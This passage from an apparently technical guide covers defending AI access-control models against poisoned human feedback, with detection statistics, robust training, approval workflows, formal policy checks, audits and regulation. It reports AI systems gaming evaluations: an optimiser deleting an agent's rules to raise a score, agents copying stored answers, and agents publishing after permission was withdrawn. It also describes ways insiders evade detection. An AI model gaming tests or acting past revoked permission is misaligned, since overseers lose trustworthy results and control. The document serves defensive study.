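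$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - 91.5)$$

The score starts at 0 and can't fall below it, so years of normal work can't offset later problems. The company investigates when the score exceeds 12. In this example, the administrator starts skimming his cases in April.

| Month | Approvals | Difference from 91.5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 91 | −0.5 | 0 |
| February | 88 | −3.5 | 0 |
| March | 92 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
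| April | 95 | +3.5 | 4.0 |
| May | 94 | +2.5 | 6.5 |
| June | 96 | +4.5 | 11.0 |
| July | 95 | +3.5 | 14.5 |

The alarm sounds in July, the fourth month of skimming. Any single month would have been weak evidence, since an unchanged administrator would approve 96 or more requests in about one month out of 40.

By a standard approximation, chance alone would set off this alarm about once every 30 to 40 years for one administrator, or once every year and a half to two years across 20 administrators. False alarms would probably be more frequent in practice, because a new project or an amended policy can also change the approval rate. If everyone's rate rises in the same month, the cause is probably a change in the requests or the policy.

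Working conditions can also change how a person judges. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how a rater's state while working could systematically shift preference labels, and whether this could happen to several raters at once. An alarm may therefore mean that an administrator is overworked. If a whole team is overworked, comparing colleagues with one another would not reveal the problem.

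CUSUM is poor at detecting small or slow changes. An administrator who approves one extra improper request a month averages 91 approvals, which is below the reference value, so his score tends to return to zero. An insider who approves contractors' exports needs even fewer improper approvals, because random assignment gives him only one of these requests every two months.

Like the download alarm that compared each month with the last, CUSUM can miss a slow rise if the company keeps updating the norm. Suppose approvals rise by half a request each month. Against a fixed norm of 90, the score passes 12 after about ten months, when the administrator is approving five extra requests a month. If the company resets the norm every month to the average of the last three, approvals are always one above the norm. The reference value is 1.5 above the norm, so the score stays at zero.

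### Tracing a bad decision to its labels

When a company finds that its model has wrongly granted an export, it can look for the labels that led to the error. If the system stores lessons as text, the company may only need to check who wrote the lesson. A neural network combines thousands of labels, so the company has to estimate how much each one contributed.

*Influence functions* estimate how a model's errors would change if one training example counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used them on reward models. The influence of example *i* is

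$$\mathcal{I}_i = -\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

Here ∇*ℓ<sub>i</sub>* is the gradient of the model's error on that example, which determines how training on it changes the weights. *H* describes how sharply error on the rest of the training data rises as the weights change, and ∇*L*<sub>trusted</sub> is the gradient of the model's error on a small set of trusted examples. A positive result means the label makes the model worse on the trusted set.

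Min and colleagues changed the labels on 6.56% of 15,000 preference pairs to favour long answers. Their method gave a randomly chosen altered pair a higher score than a randomly chosen unaltered one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For labels changed to favour flattery, the figure was 71%.

They also searched the original data, without planting any errors. People who checked the 100 most suspicious pairs judged 47 of them to be mislabelled, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. The checkers judged 38 of the suspicious labels to be correct and called the other 15 ties, so a company that deleted everything on the list would lose many good labels.

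The trusted set can be small, since 50 examples were enough in these experiments, but it has to resemble the training data. With a trusted set from a different dataset, the 80% fell to 62%. The trusted examples also determine which errors the search can find. To investigate contractors' exports, the company would need correct decisions on contractors' exports, which it lacks if every administrator has approved those exports.

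Shi and colleagues used a related method to clean the data. They identified the pairs that contributed least to safe behaviour using the same feature scores that they used to choose which labels to poison. Removing a small number of those pairs improved the reward model's safety score.

### Training that tolerates some bad labels

A company can also use a training method that limits the effect of bad labels without finding them. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) divides these methods into two groups. Some assume a particular pattern of errors, which may be unrealistic, and others are designed for the worst case within some range.

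*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method of the first type, which assumes that each label is reversed at random with a known probability *ε*. If *L*(*y*) is the model's error on the recorded label and *L*(*ȳ*) its error on the opposite label, training minimises

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y) - \varepsilon\,L(\bar{y})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

On average, the corrected error equals the error the model would have had on the true labels. The correction fails as *ε* approaches 50%, where the labels contain no information.

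An insider chooses which labels to reverse. The eleven false approvals from the earlier example are only 0.55% of the month's labels, so a correction based on that rate would change almost nothing. But they are 52% of the labels on contractors' exports, which is too high a rate for the formula to work.

Even random labeling errors can harm training. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports tests in which researchers reversed 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in safety preference data. Every training method performed worse as the share of reversed labels rose. Plain DPO was highly sensitive to the errors. Two methods with a global correction deteriorated more slowly, but their performance still dropped noticeably at the higher rates. The paper's own method, which limits the influence of updates that conflict with what the model has learned so far, did best.

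A guarantee against deliberate attacks has to cover every possible choice of labels. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), Yang, Xu and Lai provide one for an attacker who reverses up to *K* labels out of *N*. Their method, Trim-K, calculates how strongly reversing each label would change the model's training, then removes the *K* labels with the largest potential effect. It does not try to work out which labels are false. If *s*<sub>(1)</sub> is the largest effect, *s*<sub>(2)</sub> the next largest and so on, the gradient that drives training differs from the gradient on complete, honest data by at most

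$$\frac{K s_{(K+1)} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}}{N} + \frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}$$

The first term is the harm that Trim-K can do by removing honest labels, and the second is the harm from false labels that remain. The bound holds whichever labels the attacker chooses, but the company must know an upper limit on how many there are. The proof also covers only a simplified model, and the bound extends to the final model only if training stays within a limited region.

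The guarantee doesn't show that trimming is better than doing nothing. Without trimming, *K* reversed labels can change the gradient by at most the sum of the *K* largest effects divided by *N*, which is always smaller than the bound above. With 2,000 labels of equal effect and eleven reversals, the bound is 0.0055 times that effect without trimming and about 0.0165 with it. Yang and colleagues say that their bounds do not rank the methods. In their experiments, Trim-K helped most when the attacker had reversed the labels with the largest potential effects. Another result, from their earlier paper on attacks, favours the defender, because the number of reversals an attacker needs grows at least in proportion to the gradient change he has to produce.

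Trim-K would also have trouble with the contractors. It scores a label by its request, not its verdict, so an honest refusal and a false approval of the same request get the same score, and trimming could remove both.

### Limiting one person's influence

The company can cap influence without estimating who is honest, for example by allowing one vote per group, which defeated the eleven false labels. With neural networks, it can get a similar result by training several models on separate parts of the data and letting them vote.

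Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, study this arrangement, which they call a partition aggregation ensemble. Each label goes into one part only, so a false label can change at most one model's vote. If the winning answer has *n*<sub>1</sub> votes and the other has *n*<sub>2</sub>, and ties go to the winner, the result is certain to survive

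$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

false labels.

Nobody appears to have tested this on access decisions, but a company could adapt it by putting each administrator's labels in a separate part. Each administrator would then affect only one vote, however many requests he steered into his queue. If 17 of the 20 models refused a contractor's request and three approved it, seven dishonest administrators could not reverse the result.

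The guarantee assumes that each dishonest person controls only one part, so it weakens with every colluding colleague or stolen account. It also doesn't ensure that the original vote was right. The lack of data is a larger problem. Each model would learn from only one administrator's labels, which seldom include a contractor's export, so most models would have almost nothing on which to base their votes.

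Mohgaonkar and colleagues reduced the number of parts needed by calculating how many false labels it takes to change a model's vote, instead of assuming that one is enough. On a standard set of small images, ten models with this calculation could withstand up to 26.5% more false labels, at the median, than 1,000 models with the usual assumption. The calculation is exact only for idealised, infinitely wide networks. It would also help little if each part held a single administrator's labels, because that administrator could falsify all of them.

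### What detection costs administrators

Most of these checks require people to review cases that a colleague has already reviewed. Suppose the company wants to estimate the share of improper requests that an administrator misses, with a standard error of five percentage points. If the true share is 30%, the company needs about 84 improper requests with reliable answers. One in ten cases in his queue is improper, so colleagues would have to repeat more than eight months of his work.

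Adding reviewers is an inefficient way to improve accuracy when each reviewer is often wrong. *Minority Reports* (2025) derives a lower limit on how many annotators a majority vote needs to reach a target error rate, and the limit rises steeply as each annotator's error rate approaches 50%. If each administrator is wrong independently 10% of the time, five are enough to bring the majority's error rate below 1%. If each is wrong 30% of the time, it takes 31, which is more administrators than the invented company employs.

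The records amount to close surveillance of staff, because they show what each administrator looked at, how long each decision took and how often colleagues disagreed with her. If she thinks managers use the records to judge her performance, she may refuse whenever she is unsure or copy what her colleagues usually decide, and either habit would damage the labels. The company can reduce the risk by telling administrators it uses test cases, limiting who can see individual scores and treating an alarm as a reason to ask questions. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping sensitive text in an encrypted or access-controlled store, with only coded identifiers in the main log.

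Comparing people can also penalise a correct dissenter, such as the only administrator who had seen the security office's consent. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) tests Dawid–Skene on people's safety ratings of chatbot conversations. The method assumes that each conversation has one true rating, so it treated legitimate disagreement as incompetence and concentrated its estimates on "unsafe". This assumption suits access policies better, because they have one right answer more often than questions of taste do.

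Removing unreliable people can change the majority's answers as well as reduce noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing highly inconsistent annotators from preference data reversed the majority's judgement of what was harmful on 18.6% of prompts. The new majority might be more accurate, but a company that made a similar change would have to check the reversed cases against its policy before trusting them.

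The hardest case is a specialised system that only one administrator understands, because nobody else can review her cases competently and provide decisions to compare with hers. *VGGSounder* had a similar problem with its in-house experts, who had no history in the crowd's data, so it started the calculation as if each expert already had 50 correct labels for each possible answer. An administrator with that much credit who then approved ten improper requests in a row would still have an estimated accuracy of 50/60, or 83%, on improper requests. The credit would protect an honest expert from less informed colleagues' errors, but it would also help hide a dishonest one. The company would do better to have someone from outside the team check the sole administrator's written reasons against the policy, and to train another administrator who can eventually review her cases.

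## Limiting what learned feedback can change

Some bad labels will get past any detection method. A company can limit the harm by treating whatever the system learns as a proposed change that must pass several checks before it affects anyone's access.

| Stage | What the company checks | Who or what checks it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Whether a correction should teach the system anything | A second person | A false lesson that both people support |
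| Fixed limits | Whether a forbidden request could succeed | Software that applies logic | Harm that nobody thought to forbid |
| Testing | Whether the new version changes decisions it should leave alone | Software, then people for the differences | Rare triggers and slow changes |
| Auditing | Whether live decisions follow the policy | Someone outside the administrators' team | Errors too rare for the sample |
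| Recovery | Which versions, grants and labels to undo | The security office | Data that has already left the company |

### Admission: who may teach the system

The best-documented admission process belongs to Microsoft's alert-triage agent, which sorts emails that employees have reported as phishing into real threats and false alarms. Microsoft describes the process as follows:

1. An analyst who disagrees with the agent changes its classification and types a reason. The software logs the correction, but the agent learns nothing from it.
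2. If she wants the agent to learn, she selects "Use this feedback to teach the agent" and asks for an evaluation. The agent turns her reason into a general lesson and shows it to her.
3. The software checks that the lesson is relevant to the email and doesn't conflict with earlier feedback on a similar one.
4. She saves the lesson, and the agent uses it as supporting evidence when it classifies similar emails.
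5. A feedback page lists her original words, the lesson, her name and the date. A Security Administrator can reject the lesson there, and the agent then stops using it.

The agent also triages some cloud and identity alerts, but it accepts lessons only about email and similar messages. It doesn't decide who gets access to anything.

When analysts must deliberately choose to teach the agent, neither silence nor an ordinary correction changes its behaviour. This avoids the problem of silent agreement, but the agent never learns from corrections that busy analysts log without taking the extra steps.

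The preview helps an analyst notice when the lesson differs from what she meant, but it shows only the lesson's wording. Microsoft does not describe a way to test the lesson on past emails, which would show how many classifications it would change. Its guide warns against feedback such as "Mass internal emails with attachments are phishing", because such a broad statement could make the agent flag too many harmless messages.

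The conflict check can favour whoever submits a lesson first. If a dishonest analyst teaches the agent that file-sharing emails from a certain domain are legitimate, and a colleague later tries to teach it the opposite, the software reports a conflict. The colleague can reword her lesson so that it no longer contradicts the analyst's, or ask a Security Administrator to reject his. Until then, the agent keeps using the false lesson instead of hers.

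The documented process doesn't require a second person to approve a lesson before it takes effect. An earlier Microsoft page on the same agent lists a single set of permissions for viewing its results and teaching it, so anyone allowed to view the results could also teach the agent. Only rejecting a lesson requires a more senior role. The dishonest analyst's accomplice could send a harmless email from the new domain and have an employee report it. The lesson would be relevant to that email and wouldn't conflict with anything. Nobody has published a test of whether the agent would then let a real phishing email through. It might not, because a lesson is only one of several pieces of evidence.

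### Separation of duties

The usual remedy is to require a second person's approval for each proposed lesson. NIST's catalogue of security controls includes this as *dual authorization*.

Requiring a second approval for each of the invented company's 2,000 monthly labels would double the administrators' work. The company could instead require a second approval only for written lessons, the release of each retrained model and labels on sensitive requests. Approving the labels on the 50 monthly requests to export the customer database a second time would add only 2.5% to the work.

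The second person must read each proposal before approving it. If she approves 30% of proposals unread, a false lesson has at least a 30% chance of getting past her. Requiring two such approvers would reduce that minimum to 9%, provided that neither relies on the other to do the reading.

Separation of duties is weak against collusion. If a dishonest administrator can choose his approver, he needs only one accomplice to get a lesson approved. If software picks the approver at random from his 19 colleagues, the accomplice gets the case about 5% of the time. But if the administrator can withdraw a rejected lesson and submit it again, 13 attempts give him a better than even chance of reaching the accomplice. The software should therefore keep each rejection attached to the lesson and send any new version to the same approver. NIST suggests rotating approval duties to make collusion harder.

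The same principle can apply to the parts of a program, so that no component both proposes and applies a change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes PROCTOR, which improves the written instructions of AI agents that mostly review contracts. One language model diagnoses the agent's failures, a second drafts a change to the instructions, and a third, called the Teacher, grades the draft. Only a fourth component, the coordinator, can apply the change.

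But all of these models come from one family, so they may share blind spots, much as administrators can share a bias. The drafting model also retains the Teacher's objections for up to three attempts. Wahi acknowledges that a draft accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only be better at passing the Teacher's review. An insider who reads the reasons for each rejection could likewise revise a false lesson to get it accepted.

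### Fixed limits

A fixed limit is a rule on access that learning can't change, such as "No contractor may export customer records." The simplest way to enforce it is to put a short piece of ordinary software between the model and the database. This software refuses any request with the employment type "contractor", the operation "export" and the resource "customer database", whatever the model recommends. The eleven false labels from the earlier example could still teach the model to approve such requests, but the software would still refuse them.

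If the system stores what it learns as a written policy, the company can also check the policy before using it. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, do this for policies in Cedar, a language for access rules. A Cedar policy allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule applies to it and no "forbid" rule does. Let *P* be the set of all requests that the policy allows. Each check concerns a group of requests *D* and compares *P* with a reference set *R*:

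$$\text{Ceiling:}\quad P \cap D \subseteq R$$

$$\text{Floor:}\quad R \cap D \subseteq P$$

$$\text{Liveness:}\quad P \cap R \cap D \neq \varnothing$$

Within the group *D*, a ceiling check requires the policy to allow nothing outside *R*. A floor check requires it to allow everything in *R*, and a liveness check requires it to allow at least one request in *R*.

For the rule about contractors, *D* is every possible request by a contractor to export customer records, and *R* is empty, so the policy must allow none of them. Suppose the system learns a new rule from feedback: "Permit anyone assigned to a sales project to export customer records." The checking software builds a logical formula that is true when the policy would allow a contractor's export, then searches for attribute values that satisfy it. It finds the employment type "contractor" with the project type "sales" and reports this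 request as a counterexample. If someone adds the rule "Forbid contractors to export customer records", the formula has no solution, which proves that the policy blocks contractors' exports for every combination of the attributes it uses. Testing individual requests could prove this only by covering every combination.

A policy that refused everyone would pass the ceiling check but fail a floor check that requires it to allow sales employees' exports. The floor check therefore guards against over-refusal, as the broadness check does for SED's rules, but it uses a proof instead of a language model's prediction.

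These checks can find mistakes that are hard to see by reading. In the dataset built by Zhou and colleagues, one requirement lets finance managers issue payments only during business hours and only with an approved invoice, but waives the invoice when the manager is using the corporate network. Someone might naturally write the network exception as a separate permit rule. This is valid Cedar, but it also lets managers on the network issue payments at night.

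Language models often make such mistakes. On 375 test requirements, GPT-6 Astra wrote a valid policy 97.9% of the time but passed every check for only 33.6% of the requirements. Claude Opus 5 always wrote a valid policy but passed every check for only 30.7%. The best of the smaller models that the researchers trained for the task reached 48.0%. The two large models had one attempt each and no feedback from the checker, so they might do better if they could correct their errors. The trained models had an advantage because their training examples came from the same 44 subject areas as the test. Even so, a company that uses a language model to turn administrators' lessons into policy rules should check the rules before using them.

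A person still has to decide what to check. The proof also depends on accurate attributes, so it doesn't help if someone has registered a contractor as an employee. Even if the attributes are accurate, a contractor might persuade an employee to export the records for him, or get access to a backup that the system lists under another name. Symbolic checking applies to written policies, not to a neural network's weights, so a company that uses a neural network has to enforce the limit outside the model.

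A fixed limit can also be too strict. This one would block the contractor who was moving the customer database, even though he had the security office's written consent. The company could add an exception for cases where the security office has recorded its consent, but then anyone who can enter a false consent can get around the limit. The administrators whose feedback trains the model should therefore be unable to record consents or edit the limit.

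People and programs that propose changes also need to be given the limits. PROCTOR's shared instructions allowed up to four edits and three new examples per turn, but its mechanical check rejected anything above two edits and one example. This mismatch caused two rejections, which only required another attempt. But administrators who kept running into limits nobody had told them about might start looking for ways around the system.

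### Testing the new version

A change that respects every fixed limit can still make the system worse. *Regression cases* are past or invented requests with known answers, used to test every new version. Suppose the invented company has 500 of them, including ten exports by contractors. A poisoned model that fails only those ten still scores 98%, so it would pass a 97% release threshold. The company should instead require a correct answer on every sensitive case and use the overall score only for the rest.

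PROCTOR provides some evidence that reruns are worthwhile. In about 50 rounds of changes, it recorded 13 rejections and reversals. Six involved changes that had passed the mechanical checks and been approved by the Teacher, but lowered the score when the software reran the cases. One of these cut the success rate on a set of cases from 88.9% to 33.3%. The count doesn't show how many bad changes passed every check, and most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases. Reruns can take a lot of computation when a language model makes the decisions. In one round with 100 cases, the models used about 15,000 tokens (pieces of text) to diagnose, draft and grade a change, and about 45 million to test it.

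Tests can do harm if their expected answers are wrong. At one point, a data-loading fault marked an agreement as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the test counted this as an error. The optimising program then raised the score by deleting the agent's tax rules. In an access system, the policy's owner should therefore decide the answers to regression cases. If the answers came from administrators' labels, a group whose labels were poisoned would also be tested against poisoned answers.

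The test software can also produce misleading results. In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unreadable, and the software silently recorded a middling score of 3 for each one. Those scores happened to be closer to the human scores than the judge's real answers had been, so the system promoted the broken version. If the invented company's software treated unreadable answers as approvals, a model that produced only nonsense would be scored as correct on 97% of the monthly requests. Treating unreadable answers as failures would prevent this.

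A suspiciously good result can also be a warning. Wahi tested agents on contract analysis, and some of them found stored copies of the answers and got all 47 cases right. This revealed the cheating, because one case had an expected answer that no honest analysis would produce. Without access to the files, the agent scored 68.1%. An access company could add several requests with deliberately wrong recorded answers and investigate any version of its model that reproduced most of them. One such request wouldn't be enough, because a model that can only approve or refuse may match the wrong answer by mistake.

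Regression cases catch only the changes somebody thought to test for. To find others, the company can run the new version beside the old one on live requests, while only the old one's decisions take effect. In the eleven-label example, the new version would approve ten contractors' exports that the old one would refuse. Ordinary retraining might change another 90 decisions that month. A person reviewing all 100 differences would see ten of the same kind, each changed from refusal to approval.

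The comparison can't show which version is right, and it misses any mistake that both make. A hidden trigger, such as an obsolete project code, produces no difference unless it appears during the trial. The company should also compare the new version with a much older one to catch slow poisoning. A month-long trial also delays improvements by a month.

### How many decisions to audit

Once a version is live, the company can audit a random sample of its decisions. Suppose a share *f* of decisions have a certain kind of error. Each randomly chosen decision then has a probability of 1 − *f* of being free of it, and *n* of them are all free of it with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, this probability must be no more than 5%:

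$$(1-f)^n \le 0.05$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *f*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-f)}$$

For small values of *f*, this is roughly 3/*f*.

| Share of audited decisions with the error | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If the invented company's model wrongly approves all ten of the contractors' exports, that is 0.1% of its 10,000 monthly decisions. Finding the error takes about 3,000 checks, more than the 2,000 cases the administrators already review. If 200 of the month's requests concern the customer database, the ten exports are 5% of those requests. Checking 59 of them is then enough, which adds only about 3% to the review work.

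The formula treats the pool of decisions as unlimited. If the auditor draws from a single month and never checks the same decision twice, about 2,600 checks are enough in the first case and 51 in the second.

It also assumes that the auditor recognises every error she sees. If she overlooks 30% of them, the share she can detect falls from 5% to 3.5%, and she needs 85 checks instead of 59. An auditor from outside the administrators' team who doesn't see the model's recommendation is probably less likely to repeat a shared mistake.

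A clean audit does not rule out errors. If 59 checks find none, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than 5% of the decisions are wrong. For a database with 200 requests a month, that could still mean nine wrongful approvals a month.

Targeted auditing also depends on choosing the right targets. Running 59 checks on each of ten sensitive databases would take 590 checks a month and leave all other databases unexamined. The random re-review of decisions the model makes alone can cover those databases only thinly.

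### Going back to an earlier version

When an audit finds a wrongful approval, the company can quickly restore last month's model if it has kept a copy. PROCTOR similarly restores the last version of its written instructions known to be good when a change fails.

It is hard to know which version was good. If an insider began to poison the model in March and the company discovers it in September, the August version is affected too. Restoring the February version removes the poisoning, but also everything the model has learned since, including the June ban on copying customer lists to laptops. If the false labels stay in the training data, the next monthly retraining will teach the model the wrong rule again.

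Restoring the model doesn't cancel access it has already granted. If the faulty model let contractors export the customer database for three months, it may have made 30 wrongful grants. The company can find them by running every request the faulty model approved through the restored one and reviewing those the restored model refuses. It can then revoke the permissions, but it can't retrieve exported records. If grants expire after a few minutes, as in the Cisco proposal, there are fewer to revoke.

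Revocation may also come too late, because an AI agent may read an approval, prepare an action and carry it out later without checking again. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) found 17 published security advisories about approval flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what the agent did. In the other five, the approval remained valid after something it depended on had changed, such as the approved script.

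In one experiment, agents fixed software bugs and then tried to publish the result after someone had withdrawn permission to publish. All 12 releases went through when the publishing service checked only that the software was unchanged, but none did when it checked the permission again as part of publishing. In separate speed tests, such checks added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds. The same kind of check would suit the fixed limit on contractors, because someone's employment type can change between approval and export. The check protects only actions that pass through the service performing it, and it can't undo a disclosure.

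### Removing what a bad label taught

How hard it is to remove a bad label's influence depends on where the system stores what it has learned.

| | Written lesson | Neural network's weights |
|---|---|---|
| How to remove it | Delete or reject the lesson | Retrain without the label, or try machine unlearning |
| When removal takes effect | With the next request | After retraining and testing |
| How to confirm it | Read the remaining lessons, then test | Test only |
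| What may remain | Other lessons and decisions based on it | Later labels that it influenced |

In Microsoft's agent, a Security Administrator can reject a lesson with one click, and its record stays in the log for later investigation. She has to reject lessons one at a time, which would be slow if a dishonest analyst had written 200. Rejecting a lesson affects only future triage, so the company would have to re-examine alerts the agent had already dismissed because of it.

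Deleting a lesson may not remove its effects if the system has used it to form other rules. In SED, for instance, a general parent rule may remain after the company deletes the rule that led to it.

The surest way to remove the effect of false labels from a neural network is to train a new model without them, using the same starting point and the rest of the data. This may take little time for the small classifiers in many access experiments, but the new model still has to pass every test. If the company uses machine unlearning instead, it can judge the result only by how the model behaves.

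Either way, the bad labels may have influenced honest ones. Suppose the poisoned model recommended approval for contractors' exports from April to June, and administrators who saw the recommendation approved some of them. Removing the eleven original labels would leave those approvals in the data. The company therefore has to find every label that an administrator recorded on that kind of request after seeing the faulty recommendation, and either discard it or have someone judge the case again without the recommendation. It can do this only if it logged what each administrator saw.

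### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act regulates some of these risks, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. If such systems keep learning in use, their developers must remove, or at least minimise, the danger of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations (feedback loops)", and must address any such loops with suitable measures (European Commission, *Article 15*). *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly notes that a model's outputs can alter the data it later receives, which then differ from the data it learned from. An administrator's approval that only repeats the model's recommendation seems to fit this description well.

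Article 15 also requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to *data poisoning*, which it describes as attempts to manipulate the training data. It is less clear how far this covers insiders. The general duty in the same paragraph is to resist "unauthorised third parties", and an administrator is neither unauthorised nor, in the ordinary sense, a third party. But the sentence on data poisoning doesn't limit who the attacker is, so a developer would be unwise to ignore dishonest reviewers.

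None of these requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A system in use before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Retraining the same model on new labels would probably not count as a design change, but replacing a system that only recommends with one that decides and learns might.

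Most company access systems probably fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk class. *EU AI Omnibus*, a short guide for IT teams, lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, recruitment, employee evaluation and access to education among the areas in Annex III. Deciding who may open a sales file is not on that list. An access system for a power station's controls is harder to classify, because the Act covers safety components of critical infrastructure. The 2026 amendment defines these partly by whether they are meant to prevent risks to health, safety or property, and partly by whether their failure would endanger people or property. However, the original Act's explanatory text excludes components that serve only cybersecurity.

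Software that monitors the administrators may come closer to the high-risk class than the access model does. If managers judge administrators' work using an AI tool's estimates of their reliability, that could count as employee evaluation.

The amendment may also help companies look for unequal treatment. It lets developers and users of AI systems outside the high-risk class process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct certain harmful biases, particularly in systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. The company must first show that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough, and it must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

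### What NIST recommends

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning distinguishes poisoning that degrades a whole model from poisoning aimed at particular cases, such as the attack on contractors' exports. The first kind usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, while the second is much harder to defend against. NIST recommends controlling who can alter the training data, checking the data before use, and recording where it came from and whether anyone has changed it, though this guidance is voluntary for private companies.

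NIST's catalogue of security controls adds measures for the system around the model, including separation of duties, dual authorization, testing changes before they go live, and keeping earlier configurations so that an organisation can restore them. NIST wrote these controls for information systems in general, so a company has to decide to treat a monthly retraining, or a single sentence in a memory file, as a change that needs them.
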